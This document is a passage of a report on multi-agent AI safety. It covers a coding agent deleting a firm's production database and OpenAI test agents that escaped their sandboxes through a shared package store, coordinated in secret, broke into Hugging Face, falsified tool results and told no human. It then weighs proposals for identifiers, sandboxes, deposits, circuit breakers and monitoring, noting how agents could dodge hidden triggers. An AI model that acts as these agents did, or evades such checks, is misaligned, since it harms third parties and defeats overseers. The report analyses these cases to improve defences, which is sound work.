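| PocketOS had created the credential to manage web addresses | Railway's system let the same credential delete stored data |
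| Railway kept backups of the volume | The backups were on the same volume |
| Railway allowed 48 hours to reverse a deletion | This applied to its website, not to requests from software |

The agent could do little damage at Railway on its own, but with a credential that had been sitting unused in a file, it could destroy the company's records. If the credential had followed the principle of least privilege, carrying only the permissions its purpose required, the agent's mistake would not have mattered.

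The written rules were also weak because the one that the agent later quoted mentions only commands for git, a tool that tracks versions of code, so it did not clearly cover a storage volume. The model wrote the explanation that Crane calls a confession after the event, because he asked for one. The explanation fits the known events but does not prove what led the model to act.

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. On Saturday his customers, the rental firms, had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. He spent the day rebuilding bookings from payments, calendars and emails, and PocketOS restored a backup that was three months old.

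In Railway's reply, Abdelwahab wrote that the system honoured the request, as it would any other, because it carried a valid credential. Railway later recovered all the data. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) then announced that deletions requested by software could also be reversed for 48 hours. The company already knew that these deletions could not be undone. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee tells another customer seeking help with data lost around 13 April that such deletions are immediate and permanent.

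Crane mainly blames Cursor and Railway. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* questions Crane's decision to store the credential where he did. Both criticisms can be right, since a change by Cursor, Railway or Crane's company might have prevented the loss.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI published its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives a partly independent account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

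The agents were copies of general models rather than narrow services. About 95% of those involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The case is therefore poor evidence of how a translation service and a booking service would behave together. It is much better evidence about keeping agents apart, since OpenAI meant to do that here and failed.

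In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to use a particular weakness in a program to obtain a secret code. Its instructions allowed it to use only that weakness. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without direct internet access or a tool for contacting other agents. But all the agents could reach one shared store of software packages, which OpenAI provided so they could install what they needed.

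On 8 July an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in the store, where other agents could read it. Wijk and colleagues found that by 13 July about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there. Flaws in the store also let agents reach the internet. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, using weaknesses in its software and login details that its users had accidentally made public. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 of the platform's servers and copied four private code repositories.

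The attack could not have improved the agents' scores. Many had already worked out their secret codes by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected a grader to read their records and reject the codes. They got this idea from a published paper about the test, and they searched Hugging Face largely for clues about the grader. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check. Hundreds of agents acted on the same mistake, which they spread in their messages to one another instead of correcting.

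### Who noticed the attack

Hugging Face detected the break-in before OpenAI did. It had locked the remaining agents out by 13 July, and it disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports. OpenAI had received earlier signs of trouble, which its technical report describes:

| Date | Sign | Response |
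|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet | Those who led the July response did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | Staff traced a security alert to ExploitGym agents that were using the store to communicate | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After heavy use by agents made the store fail, staff found signs of an intruder with administrator powers | OpenAI rebuilt the store, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
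| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began stopping the test and connected the two events on 20 July |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings the company missed or failed to act on. The table supports this, particularly for June, when staff had identified both the test and the message board. Drexler expected small failures to give developers practice before large ones. Here the small failures came first, but staff treated them mainly as ordinary security faults and restarted the tests.

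None of the agents told a human about the attack either. Many recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task, and at least one refused to take part, but Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human. Some reasoned that reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it. Drexler's case against collusion relies on a single critic being able to expose a deception, which an agent does not do by merely declining to take part.

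### Separate agents with a shared channel

A list of permitted connections would have shown every agent linked to the store and none linked to another agent. But any place that all the agents can read from and write to connects them to each other. With 1,200 agents, the store opened a channel between each of the 1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400 possible pairs.

It also let agents leave information for later agents. One that was running low on computing budget left its notes for a new agent with the same task and more budget. Rebuilding the store in early July had erased the previous messages, but agents found another way to leave messages about a day after the tests resumed. The rebuild also did not change what the research model had learned. OpenAI had trained it while the earlier message board was in use, and later found that serious unauthorised communication had become more frequent during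 training.

Narrow services could have a similar weakness without any intention to communicate. For example, the hospital's booking service receives only an urgency score, but if all four firms' services can read and write the same folder of temporary files, it can also read the symptoms. The hospital would have to check what each service can read from shared storage as well as what it receives directly.

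Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. They did not compare it with one agent that had the group's whole computing budget, so some of the gain may have come from extra computation. The group also benefited because some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. A single agent could not have done this without giving up its own attempt at the task.

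One agent took on much of the role of an orchestrator, though nobody had appointed one. While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the message board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Coordination was still uneven, and agents sometimes overwrote one another's work. The group pursued a shared aim that no person had set, even though the design was meant to keep its members apart. This counts against Drexler's hope that developers can prevent such behaviour, but he was writing about bounded services, and these agents were built to be persistent.

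### The limits of case reports

These three failures became public because they were sudden and somebody outside could see them. Share prices are public, Crane chose to post his story, and Hugging Face announced the break-in. A slower harm may never be reported. If the hospital's services delay one patient in a thousand by six weeks, no single moment would lead anybody to announce an incident. Pricing programs that keep prices slightly too high would be just as hard to notice. Legal duties to report incidents could reveal more cases, but only those that somebody recognises.

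Failure reports also don't count the runs in which nothing went wrong. Suppose coding agents delete 100 live databases in a year. That is one per 10,000 sessions if there were a million comparable sessions, but one per ten million if there were a billion. Anthropic's usage data contain millions of ordinary actions but don't record how many ended in harm, so the two can't simply be combined into a failure rate.

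The Hugging Face figures look more like a rate, since Wijk and colleagues give both the number of agents that joined and a rough number launched. We still can't use the share that joined to predict what would happen in another test, because the agents influenced one another, which makes the 700 closer to one failure than to 700 separate ones. Over 90% of the agents active on the message board during the attack took part, often soon after they found it.

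The parties also wrote much of the evidence themselves. Crane posted after he had contacted lawyers and while his data was still missing. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, lists "significant data loss", although Railway later recovered the data. The entry's summary is marked as AI-generated. Incident counts based on such entries may reflect only the first accounts of what happened.

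OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. However, it made this claim after using the incident to improve how its monitors detect this behaviour, so the claim doesn't show that they would catch an unfamiliar kind. OpenAI also reports that none of the attempts it saw to falsify tool records affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately receive. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool results, all apparently small tests, in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 agent records that OpenAI gave them. The two statements may refer to different logs, but someone who read only OpenAI's report would not learn that the investigators' records contained false entries.

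Wijk and colleagues also worked under limits. They spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text. They also had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They found errors in the agents' analysis and could not rule out deliberate deception.

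Their agreement with OpenAI excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent investigators to examine both and accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. The published explanation of how training contributed to the attack comes from OpenAI's own review.

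## Proposed rules for how services identify themselves, connect and trade

PocketOS and OpenAI each relied on limits that one company had set for its own systems. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev and colleagues, gives the fullest proposal for common rules across a whole market of AI agents. An agent would have to identify itself, register a role and sometimes pay a deposit before it could trade. Tomašev and colleagues wrote the rules for a future network that might become generally intelligent as a whole, but most of the rules would also suit the hospital's four services. The paper reports no trial of the design and acknowledges that many of the measures still need development.

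The framework has four layers:

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Set the terms on which agents meet and trade | Sandboxes, identifiers, deposits, circuit breakers |
| Baseline agent safety | Hold each agent to minimum standards | Certified resistance to attack, a reliable way to stop the agent |
| Monitoring and oversight | Detect failures that the rules did not prevent | Risk indicators, trained human overseers |
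| Regulation | Give the market an outside authority | Legal liability, insurance, limits on monopoly |

Tomašev and colleagues expect any single measure to fail sometimes, so they rely on layers that fail for different reasons. This defence would be weaker if the layers' errors were correlated, for example because the traders, monitors and judges all ran on the same model.

### Sandboxes with controlled openings

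The market would run in a sandbox, cut off from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through approved gateways, and a person would check payments, code and messages before they took effect outside. Tomašev and colleagues prefer a "permeable" sandbox, whose designers list, monitor and control every opening, because a completely isolated market would be safest but couldn't book a real appointment.

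Every opening that makes the market useful could also let something dangerous out. OpenAI's tests had this problem in July 2026, when agents used the store of software packages they needed for their work to reach one another and then the internet. Human reviewers may also be unable to keep up. The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and reading them at 30 seconds each would have taken about 580 hours. Tomašev and colleagues add that a very capable system might deliberately overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers.

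They suggest starting with narrow, easily controlled uses. The hospital could run its services in a sandbox that only let them update the clinic's calendar and text patients. That would keep the letter from reaching strangers, but a hidden line in the letter could still get a patient moved to the first slot, because the sandbox allows calendar changes.

### Identifiers and legal owners

Under the proposed rules, a central directory would give each agent a unique cryptographic identifier and link it to the verified legal identity of the agent's owner. Agents could not enter the market without this link, even if other agents helped create them. Each agent would sign its messages with a secret key, and anyone could check the signature against a public key in the directory.

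*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes IDs for instances of AI systems. An instance is roughly one user's session with a system. Two instances of the same model can behave differently, for example because an attacker has hijacked one. An ID would carry facts about its instance, such as past incidents and links to any instances that it created or that created it.

Suppose a user sets up an agent to make scam calls, and the agent creates sub-agents with several AI providers. If the telephone company records each sub-agent's ID, the police can follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could also trace internet addresses, so in this case the IDs might only save time.

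An attacker could alter an ID in transit, forge one in somebody else's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encryption protects against alteration, and digital signatures protect against forgery. Preventing an attacker from attaching a genuine ID to a different agent requires a secure link between the ID and each of the agent's outputs. Chan and colleagues suggest creating this link by adapting an existing standard for tracing the origin of digital content.

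They recommend only limited experiments, mainly where AI systems make large payments or contact people. They would still let agents without IDs use services, perhaps at a slower rate. Records attached to an ID can expose a user's private life, and a stolen ID can lead to accusations against an innocent person. IDs are also easy to evade, because a user can lend one or break the link between sessions by copying the contents of one into a new one.

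The stricter rule from Tomašev and colleagues suits a closed market, whose operator can turn agents away. On the open internet, it could shut out people who run their own models, unless they had a simple way to get an ID. Links between parent and child agents don't cover agents that a firm hires from strangers. The hospital's extraction firm might check the ID of the terminology service it found in a directory, but the hospital would not learn of that service unless the extraction firm reported it.

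### Roles and barriers between markets

Each agent would also register one or more roles, such as "data analyst" or "code executor", and the market's software would limit each role to the tools and data it needs, a principle known as least privilege. For example, the booking service's role would let it write to the calendar but not read the symptom list.

A role helps only if the system that receives a request enforces it. In the PocketOS case, a directory entry would have changed nothing unless Railway had checked it before deleting the data. Roles also mean little for agents with a general tool such as a web browser.

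Nobody can list in advance everything an agent will need access to. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) raised this difficulty in a February 2026 concept paper and asked whether permissions should adapt while an agent works, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. That would limit an agent's access at any one moment, but a person or system would have to judge each request for more.

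Tomašev and colleagues also propose dividing the market into sub-markets. An agent in a sub-market for running code could call an agent in a sub-market for data only through a slow, monitored gateway. Such barriers control connections as well as agents. This matters because Franco and Gershenson proved that approving agents one at a time can't separate every safe pair from every unsafe one.

But the barrier stops only direct calls. In the earlier example, someone who holds *a* and *c* could get *b* from service A in one sub-market, carry it to service B in another, and obtain *d*. To prevent this, the gateway would have to recognise *b* as dangerous, or the operator would have to link both purchases to the same buyer.

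### Certificates, reputation and deposits

Safety checks take time and computing power. Suppose a task costs 12p with an agent that runs the checks and 10p with one that doesn't. Buyers who can't tell them apart will choose the cheaper agent, and the safer one will lose business. Tomašev and colleagues want certificates that let safer agents charge more. This would work if buyers valued the certificate at more than 2p per task and trusted whoever issued it.

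That trust can be misplaced. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often skipped checks it claimed to make. A 2009 study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without one. A certificate that is easy to get may appeal most to firms that couldn't earn trust in other ways.

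A reputation system would give agents access according to their past conduct. An owner could cheat by creating many agents that praise one another, or by replacing an agent that has a bad record with a new one. Verified ownership makes this harder, though an owner can still set up a new company. The record may also be out of date. If the hospital's scoring firm replaces its model, the old model's years of good results are weak evidence about the new one.

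For high-stakes tasks, the agent would also put down a deposit and lose it if an independent AI overseer found its actions malicious or negligent. Suppose an owner gains *G* when the agent misbehaves and has paid a deposit *D*. The overseer confiscates the deposit with probability *p* after misbehaviour and with probability *f* after honest work. An owner who cares only about money does better with an honest agent when

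*G* < (*p* − *f*) × *D*

If an agent gains £100 by misbehaving, and the overseer catches half of all misbehaviour but wrongly punishes 1% of honest work, the deposit has to exceed about £204. Honest agents then lose about £2 per task on average to the overseer's mistakes, which is a heavy cost if they earn only £5 per task. If the overseer can't distinguish honest work from misbehaviour, it punishes both equally often, and no deposit is large enough.

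Tomašev and colleagues face the same problem with smart contracts, which are programs that release a payment automatically when its conditions are met. A program can check whether a translation arrived on time, but it needs an AI judge to decide whether the translation is good. Someone could manipulate the judge, so they say independent bodies should provide it and test it strictly. Even an independent judge might overlook the missing "not" if it ran on the same model as the translation firm's service.

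Deposits also influence owners more directly than agents. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though the attack could not have improved their scores. A deposit might have made OpenAI more careful, but there is little reason to think it would have deterred the agents.

### A fee for adding redundant data

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. Economists often recommend a charge equal to that cost, called a Pigouvian tax, so that whoever causes it has a reason to stop. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to a shared database that agents search. If one agent fills it with unverified summaries and near-duplicates, every other agent's searches become less accurate and more expensive.

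Their answer is a fee that software calculates when an agent submits new data. An entry that is 95% redundant with verified entries would cost a lot to add, and a new, verifiable one would cost little. They give no formula for the fee, but the monthly harm from a batch of entries could be written as

harm = *Q* × (*c* + *e* × *L*)

Here *Q* is the number of searches that other agents make in a month, *c* is the extra computing cost of each search, *e* is the extra chance of a wrong result, and *L* is the average loss from a wrong result. *Q* excludes the agent's own searches because the agent already bears their extra costs.

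Suppose an agent adds 1,000 near-duplicates to a database that other agents search 100,000 times a month. Each search then costs 0.001p more, and one in 10,000 returns a wrong result that costs its user 50p. The harm is 100,000 × (0.001p + 0.005p), or £6 a month. That is 0.6p per entry per month, so an entry that stays for a year should cost the agent about 7p.

The operator can count the searches and measure how much computing they use. It would have to run the same sample of searches with and without the new entries to find *e*. The loss is the hardest to measure because it depends on the user. A wrong result might do no harm to a travel agent but delay a patient's diagnosis.

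Similarity to existing entries is much easier to calculate, but it can be a poor guide to harm. Suppose the database contains the verified entry "the pain eases with rest", and an agent submits the correction "the pain does not ease with rest". The two share almost all their words, so the software might treat the correction as redundant and charge a high fee for it. Tomašev and colleagues accept that redundancy is sometimes useful, and that applying the fee more widely would require a way to estimate the value of information for each kind of problem.

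They also suggest a very small tax on every interaction between agents, to discourage spam and rapid automated requests. The tax would make useful messages more expensive too, including requests from one service for another to check its work.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that slows or stops activity when a measured risk passes a threshold. In the proposed market, it could trip if transactions rose suddenly, one group captured most of the computing power, or many new tools were built at once. A mild response would raise costs for the agents involved or limit how often they could make requests. A severe one would pause all non-essential activity until someone identified the problem. If the agents' collective abilities grew too fast, the operator could also quarantine some agents or disable tools for self-modification.

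Financial markets already use such rules. The five-second pause during the 2010 flash crash is an encouraging example, although nobody knows how prices would have moved without it. But the pause applied to E-mini futures, which all traded on one exchange, and agents that trade openly with each other have no shared exchange.

A breaker also has to measure the right activity. At OpenAI, a breaker that counted messages on permitted channels between agents would have counted none. A limit on use of the package store might have worked better.

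Agents could learn to stay just below a known threshold, so Tomašev and colleagues would keep the triggers hidden and change them. But honest firms wouldn't know the triggers either, so the hospital could not tell how much activity would halt its bookings. Somebody would also have to decide beforehand whether those bookings were essential.

### Infrastructure that firms can add piece by piece

Tomašev and colleagues design a market that agents need permission to enter. Chan and colleagues (2025) propose agent infrastructure, shared systems outside the agents that shape what they do without retraining them, much as traffic lights direct drivers. These systems would connect an agent's actions to a person or firm, govern its dealings with others, and help repair any damage. Firms could add many of them to the existing internet one at a time.

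Some of these proposals are useful even if few firms adopt them. One is a rollback system, which reverses an agent's actions. Railway has a small version that lets users undo deletions within 48 hours, and it wouldn't need any other company's agreement to extend this to requests from software. An agent's ID, by contrast, is useful only if others recognise it. Rollbacks can't reverse a physical injury, and Chan and colleagues warn that users may supervise their agents less if somebody else pays to undo the mistakes.

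Websites could also give agents a separate entrance, which Chan and colleagues call an agent channel. If malicious text began to spread from agent to agent, a website could close the channel and stay open to people. Agents' owners would have a reason to use the channel if it was faster or more reliable than the ordinary website. That advantage shrinks as agents get better at using ordinary websites, so websites may need to introduce these channels soon. Some agents in the AI Agent Index were already passing themselves off as ordinary browsers.

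Commitment devices, which enforce agreements between agents, could do good or harm. They could enforce catch limits that save a shared fishing lake, but sellers could also use them to enforce an agreement to keep prices high. Chan and colleagues note that better cooperation between agents can come at the expense of everyone outside the agreement.

### What was in use by late 2026

By November 2026, firms had working tools for connecting agents, checking their credentials and isolating them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) lists many of these tools and argues that none establishes who is legally responsible for an agent. Its writers have an interest in this conclusion because they promote their own registry of agents as the solution, but they describe the tools' purpose fairly. A valid credential shows that a system authorised an agent to act, but not whether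 the person behind it had the legal authority to do so.

A few identifier schemes for agents are at an early stage. *AICID* (2026) presents a prototype registry for AI systems that contribute to research. Each record is meant to include the underlying model and version, the human operator, and the papers or datasets the system worked on.

| Proposed measure | Closest thing in use | What remains untested |
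|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed market | NVIDIA's platform isolates each agent and can quarantine one from separate hardware | A sandbox that many firms share |
| Identifier tied to an owner | Microsoft Entra Agent ID manages the identities of a firm's agents | A common directory of agents and their legal owners |
| Least privilege | The OAuth 2.1 standard gives software limited access to an account | Registered roles that every firm enforces |
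| Reputation and deposits | People who trade online use ratings and escrow | The same tools with AI traders and AI judges |
| Fee for redundant data | None; it is a worked idea | Whether an operator can measure the harm |
| Circuit breakers | Exchanges pause trading | Triggers for agents with no exchange in common |

NIST is working on some of the gaps. Its February 2026 *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three aims: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. The concept paper on identity came out the same month. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards*, the project could build on existing standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE, which gives running programs identities that other programs can verify.

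*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which NIST published on 27 October, draws on more than 600 responses to the concept paper. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises its ten tenets. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke. The system that decides what an agent may do should be separate from the agent's own decisions about what to try. The tenets closely match the rules on identity and roles from Tomašev and colleagues, but they are only guidance. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all of them, and it still has to run demonstrations and write a practical guide.

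In the same month, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Its ten practices are voluntary and mainly concern companies that train or test highly capable agents. One is to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work. OpenAI's experience in July shows why, since rebuilding the package store stopped its agents' messages only briefly.

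### A separation of powers for agents

Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, objects that a single agent can usually plan its work, carry it out and judge the result. Ruan would divide these powers as constitutions do. A legislative branch sets the rules for each task, an executive branch does the work inside protected hardware, and a judicial branch checks the result before anyone releases it or takes an irreversible step. At the hospital, managers would set the rules for urgent cases, the booking service would propose a slot, and a separate checker would approve it before the patient received a message.

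Drexler's open agency model similarly separates planning, action and review. Tomašev and colleagues rely more on prices and conditions of entry, whereas Ruan relies on limiting each agent's authority so that none can act alone. But Ruan also includes deposits and taxes on monopoly, so the two designs overlap.

Ruan argues that this removes the cost disadvantage of safe agents, because every agent in the system goes through the same checks. That is true inside the system, but customers can still take their work to a cheaper market without the checks. To prevent this, Ruan's institutions would need the backing of a law or a large group of buyers.

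The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and it comes from the NetX Foundation, whose design uses the foundation's own digital token. The paper's main example, a payment that crosses several countries, is a design rather than a trial. Ruan cites experiments that measure the problem, including a benchmark in which mixed attacks on agents succeeded 84.3% of the time on average, but they don't test the proposed remedy.

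### Control of the registry

Most of these rules need a central operator. Whoever runs the directory could cancel an agent's identity, freeze its deposit and refuse it entry. A large AI company that gained control of the directory could use these powers against its competitors. Tomašev and colleagues also worry that a powerful group of agents could capture the infrastructure and disable the safeguards or turn them against others. They call for ways to keep the operators accountable but don't design them.

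Ruan proposes putting overseers and the agents they oversee in separate institutions. This may help, but the same company could own both institutions, or both could run on the same model. Disputes would go to an organisation whose members govern it through a blockchain. If votes depend on how many tokens a member holds, as they often do in such organisations, a rich member could buy control.

Several competing registries would each have less power. But an agent that one registry expelled could join another, and the registries might not recognise one another's identifiers. Chan and colleagues point out that a dominant firm may prefer such incompatibility because it keeps customers from leaving, as when a restaurant can't move its Yelp profile to Google.

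Even an honest operator can leave everyone with a poor design. The protocol that directs traffic between the internet's networks doesn't verify a network's claim that it can reach an address, which is how a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube at home in 2008 accidentally took the site down worldwide. Networks have still been slow to adopt a version that verifies such claims, partly because each gains little from switching until many others do.

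## Proposals for monitoring combined systems

A registry can link an agent to its owner, but it doesn't record what the agent does with other agents. To monitor this, someone has to record what passes between systems, combine records that different firms hold, and decide what should raise an alarm. Researchers have tested few of the proposals for doing this. They have mainly tested methods for tracing a failure to the step that caused it, and the best of these still choose the wrong step about half the time on the standard benchmark.

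### What to record and who can see it

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed three measures. An identifier lets others see that they are dealing with an AI agent, and sometimes which one. Real-time monitoring checks an agent's activity as it happens, so that somebody can stop the agent. An activity log records inputs and outputs for later investigation.

Systems can be monitored without logs. A messaging service can automatically delete a harmful message without keeping a copy, and some cloud companies promise not to log business customers' use of a language model but still check it for abuse. But a live check has to decide at once, so it works best for clear rules. For example, software can immediately block the hospital's booking service from opening the symptom list. A symptom list without a date breaks no rule, so a live check would let it through, and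 someone would need the logs to find out why the patient waited six weeks.

A company that runs an AI system can see all of its inputs and outputs, while a company that provides a tool sees only the requests for that tool. Suppose every firm that handled the referral letter kept a full log, including the terminology firm that the extraction service found in a directory.

| Who keeps the log | What it contains | The missing link |
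|---|---|---|
| Translation firm | The letter in both languages | What happened because of the translation |
| Extraction firm | The English letter, the symptom list, the request to the terminology firm | How the scoring service read the list |
| Terminology firm | One passage and its code | Which hospital and patient the passage concerned |
| Scoring firm | The symptom list, the age, the score | The date in the original letter |
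| Booking firm | The score, the contact details, the appointment | The symptoms behind the score |
| Hospital | Everything it exchanged with its four firms | The terminology firm's part in the work |

The translation firm could find the missing "not" in its own log, but it has no reason to look because it never hears about the six-week wait. The missing date is harder to find. The extraction firm's log shows a date in the letter and none in the list, as its contract specified, and the scoring firm's log shows that the list was scored correctly, so somebody has to read both logs together to find the fault.

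The hospital could make this possible by giving each letter a reference number and requiring every firm to pass it on to any firm it hires. Without that number, the terminology firm's entry would be one of thousands, with nothing to show which letter it belongs to.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a provenance log, a record that lets an outcome be traced back through the systems and inputs that produced it. It would include prompts, tool calls and the state of the agents' surroundings as well as their outputs. To prevent tampering, each entry would carry a code calculated from its own text and from the code before it:

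code*ₙ* = *H*(entry*ₙ*, code*ₙ*₋₁)

*H* is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. Altering an old entry therefore changes every later code, and anyone who kept a copy of a later code can detect the change. This protects entries only after someone has written them. If the scoring firm replaces its model and never records the replacement, the codes will still match.

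Logs also have to be kept long enough. Chan and colleagues point out that harm can appear after an agent has finished, and that a new agent may continue an old one's work. They cite a "no logging" arrangement from Google under which the company kept records for 72 hours, far less time than the patient waited.

### Inferring a purpose from service calls

Complete logs are too large to read, so monitors need a way to summarise what a group of systems is doing. Drexler suggests looking at which services a system calls. In his framework, every large task has a footprint, the set of smaller tasks it involves, and an observer can recognise the large task from its footprint without understanding how any of the services work. In his food-production example, a call to a neurotoxin service would stand out because it falls outside the footprint of food production. An operator could also block some kinds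 of task in advance.

Some legitimate work would set off the same alarm. For example, a food company might ask a chemistry service about toxins so it can test its shellfish. The method would also miss harmful work made up of calls that each look ordinary, as the steps that identified Governor Weld's hospital records would have.

The footprint is complete only if the system has to call a service for each thing it does. Drexler argued that a system trained with access to an efficient outside service would not waste resources developing the same ability itself. Any use of that ability would then appear as a call. But a general language model already has many such abilities and may do the chemistry without calling anything. General-purpose tools such as browsers cause a similar problem, because they leave much the same footprint whatever the job.

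Somebody must also be able to see all the calls. Chan and colleagues warn that a user can build an agent from several companies' systems, none of which seems important enough on its own for its company to monitor. They suggest that firms renting out computing power could notice very large deployments, but small ones would use too little to stand out.

### Watching the interaction graph

Monitors could also watch the interaction graph for stable, closely linked groups of agents, which Tomašev and colleagues call intelligence cores, and for sudden jumps in what agents can solve together. A jump would be more worrying if the same agents were also gaining resources and coordinating more closely.

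One simple measure of how tightly a group is linked is its density, the share of possible links that exist:

density = links / [*n*(*n* − 1)/2]

Ten agents that all talk to one another have all 45 possible links, a density of 100%, while an orchestrator with nine helpers has only 9, a density of 20%. An alarm set at 50% would flag the first group and miss the second, even though teams with an orchestrator can far outperform a single agent, as they did on financial analysis. Lowering the threshold would flag many ordinary business arrangements, because the hospital and its four suppliers, like almost any supply chain, are a stable group that exchanges data all day.

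The graph also depends on knowing which agent is which. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents can be deleted, restarted or copied, or can work through others. Methods developed for human social networks would need to allow for this, they say. If a group replaced all its members every hour, software that tracked individual agents would find no stable group. A graph of permitted connections also would not have revealed OpenAI's agents coordinating through a shared package store.

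Monitoring for jumps in ability can also produce false alarms. A jump might come from one firm changing its harness, as with GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. That would be important to know, but it wouldn't mean that a collective had formed. This kind of monitoring would also miss slow improvement, and it can only detect gains on problems that somebody gives the agents.

Puelma Touzel offers a way to detect organisation before it appears. In the model of agents that settle into two roles, chance differences between agents' records fade more slowly as the loop gain approaches 1. In simplified form, for a single setting,

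spread of records = spread without feedback / (1 − loop gain)

The spread, measured here as a variance, is twice its no-feedback level at a loop gain of 0.5, five times at 0.8 and ten times at 0.9. A platform that measured the spread could infer the loop gain and, with several settings, estimate whether roles would appear one at a time or in an avalanche.

The platform would need to see the agents' records and know what their spread would be without feedback. Puelma Touzel adds that small samples blur the estimate and that slow changes in the agents' conventions can make it outdated. A sudden change, such as an upgrade that pushed the loop gain past 1, would leave no time for a warning. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a real platform.

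### Tracing a failure to one system and step

After a failure, an investigator wants to know which system caused it and when. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned this question into a test called Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 teams of AI agents. The correct answer in each case is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

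Three expert annotators took 84.3 hours to find these answers for the 184 failures, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Zhang and colleagues then tried three automated methods. A language model either read the whole record at once, went through it step by step, or repeatedly narrowed it to the half identified as containing the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

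Later methods give the model more structure to work with. *AgenTracer* trains a small model for the task, using failures created by replaying runs and inserting faults. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports separate results for teams designed by an algorithm and for one designed by people. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model map which steps used information from which earlier ones, then follows suspicious steps forwards and backwards along these links. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test built from 220 failures, with records of what each component received as well as what it produced.

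| Source | Failures tested | Right system | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* | Who&When, teams designed by an algorithm | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* | Who&When, team designed by people | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
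| Deng and colleagues | Failures with one inserted error | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | New test, full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | New test, reduced records (outputs only) | 54% | 17% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the models differ and some methods had access to the correct answer to the team's task. Part of the progress comes from newer models. When Deng and colleagues reran the 2025 halving method with three 2026 models, it found the right step in 31.5% to 37.5% of cases.

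In the last two rows, the most useful comparison for the hospital, removing the inputs and the system description nearly halved the accuracy for steps. Chen and colleagues also estimate that people can't reliably trace at least 21% of the Who&When failures from outputs alone. An investigator with only one firm's log would usually have even less information, since whole steps would be missing.

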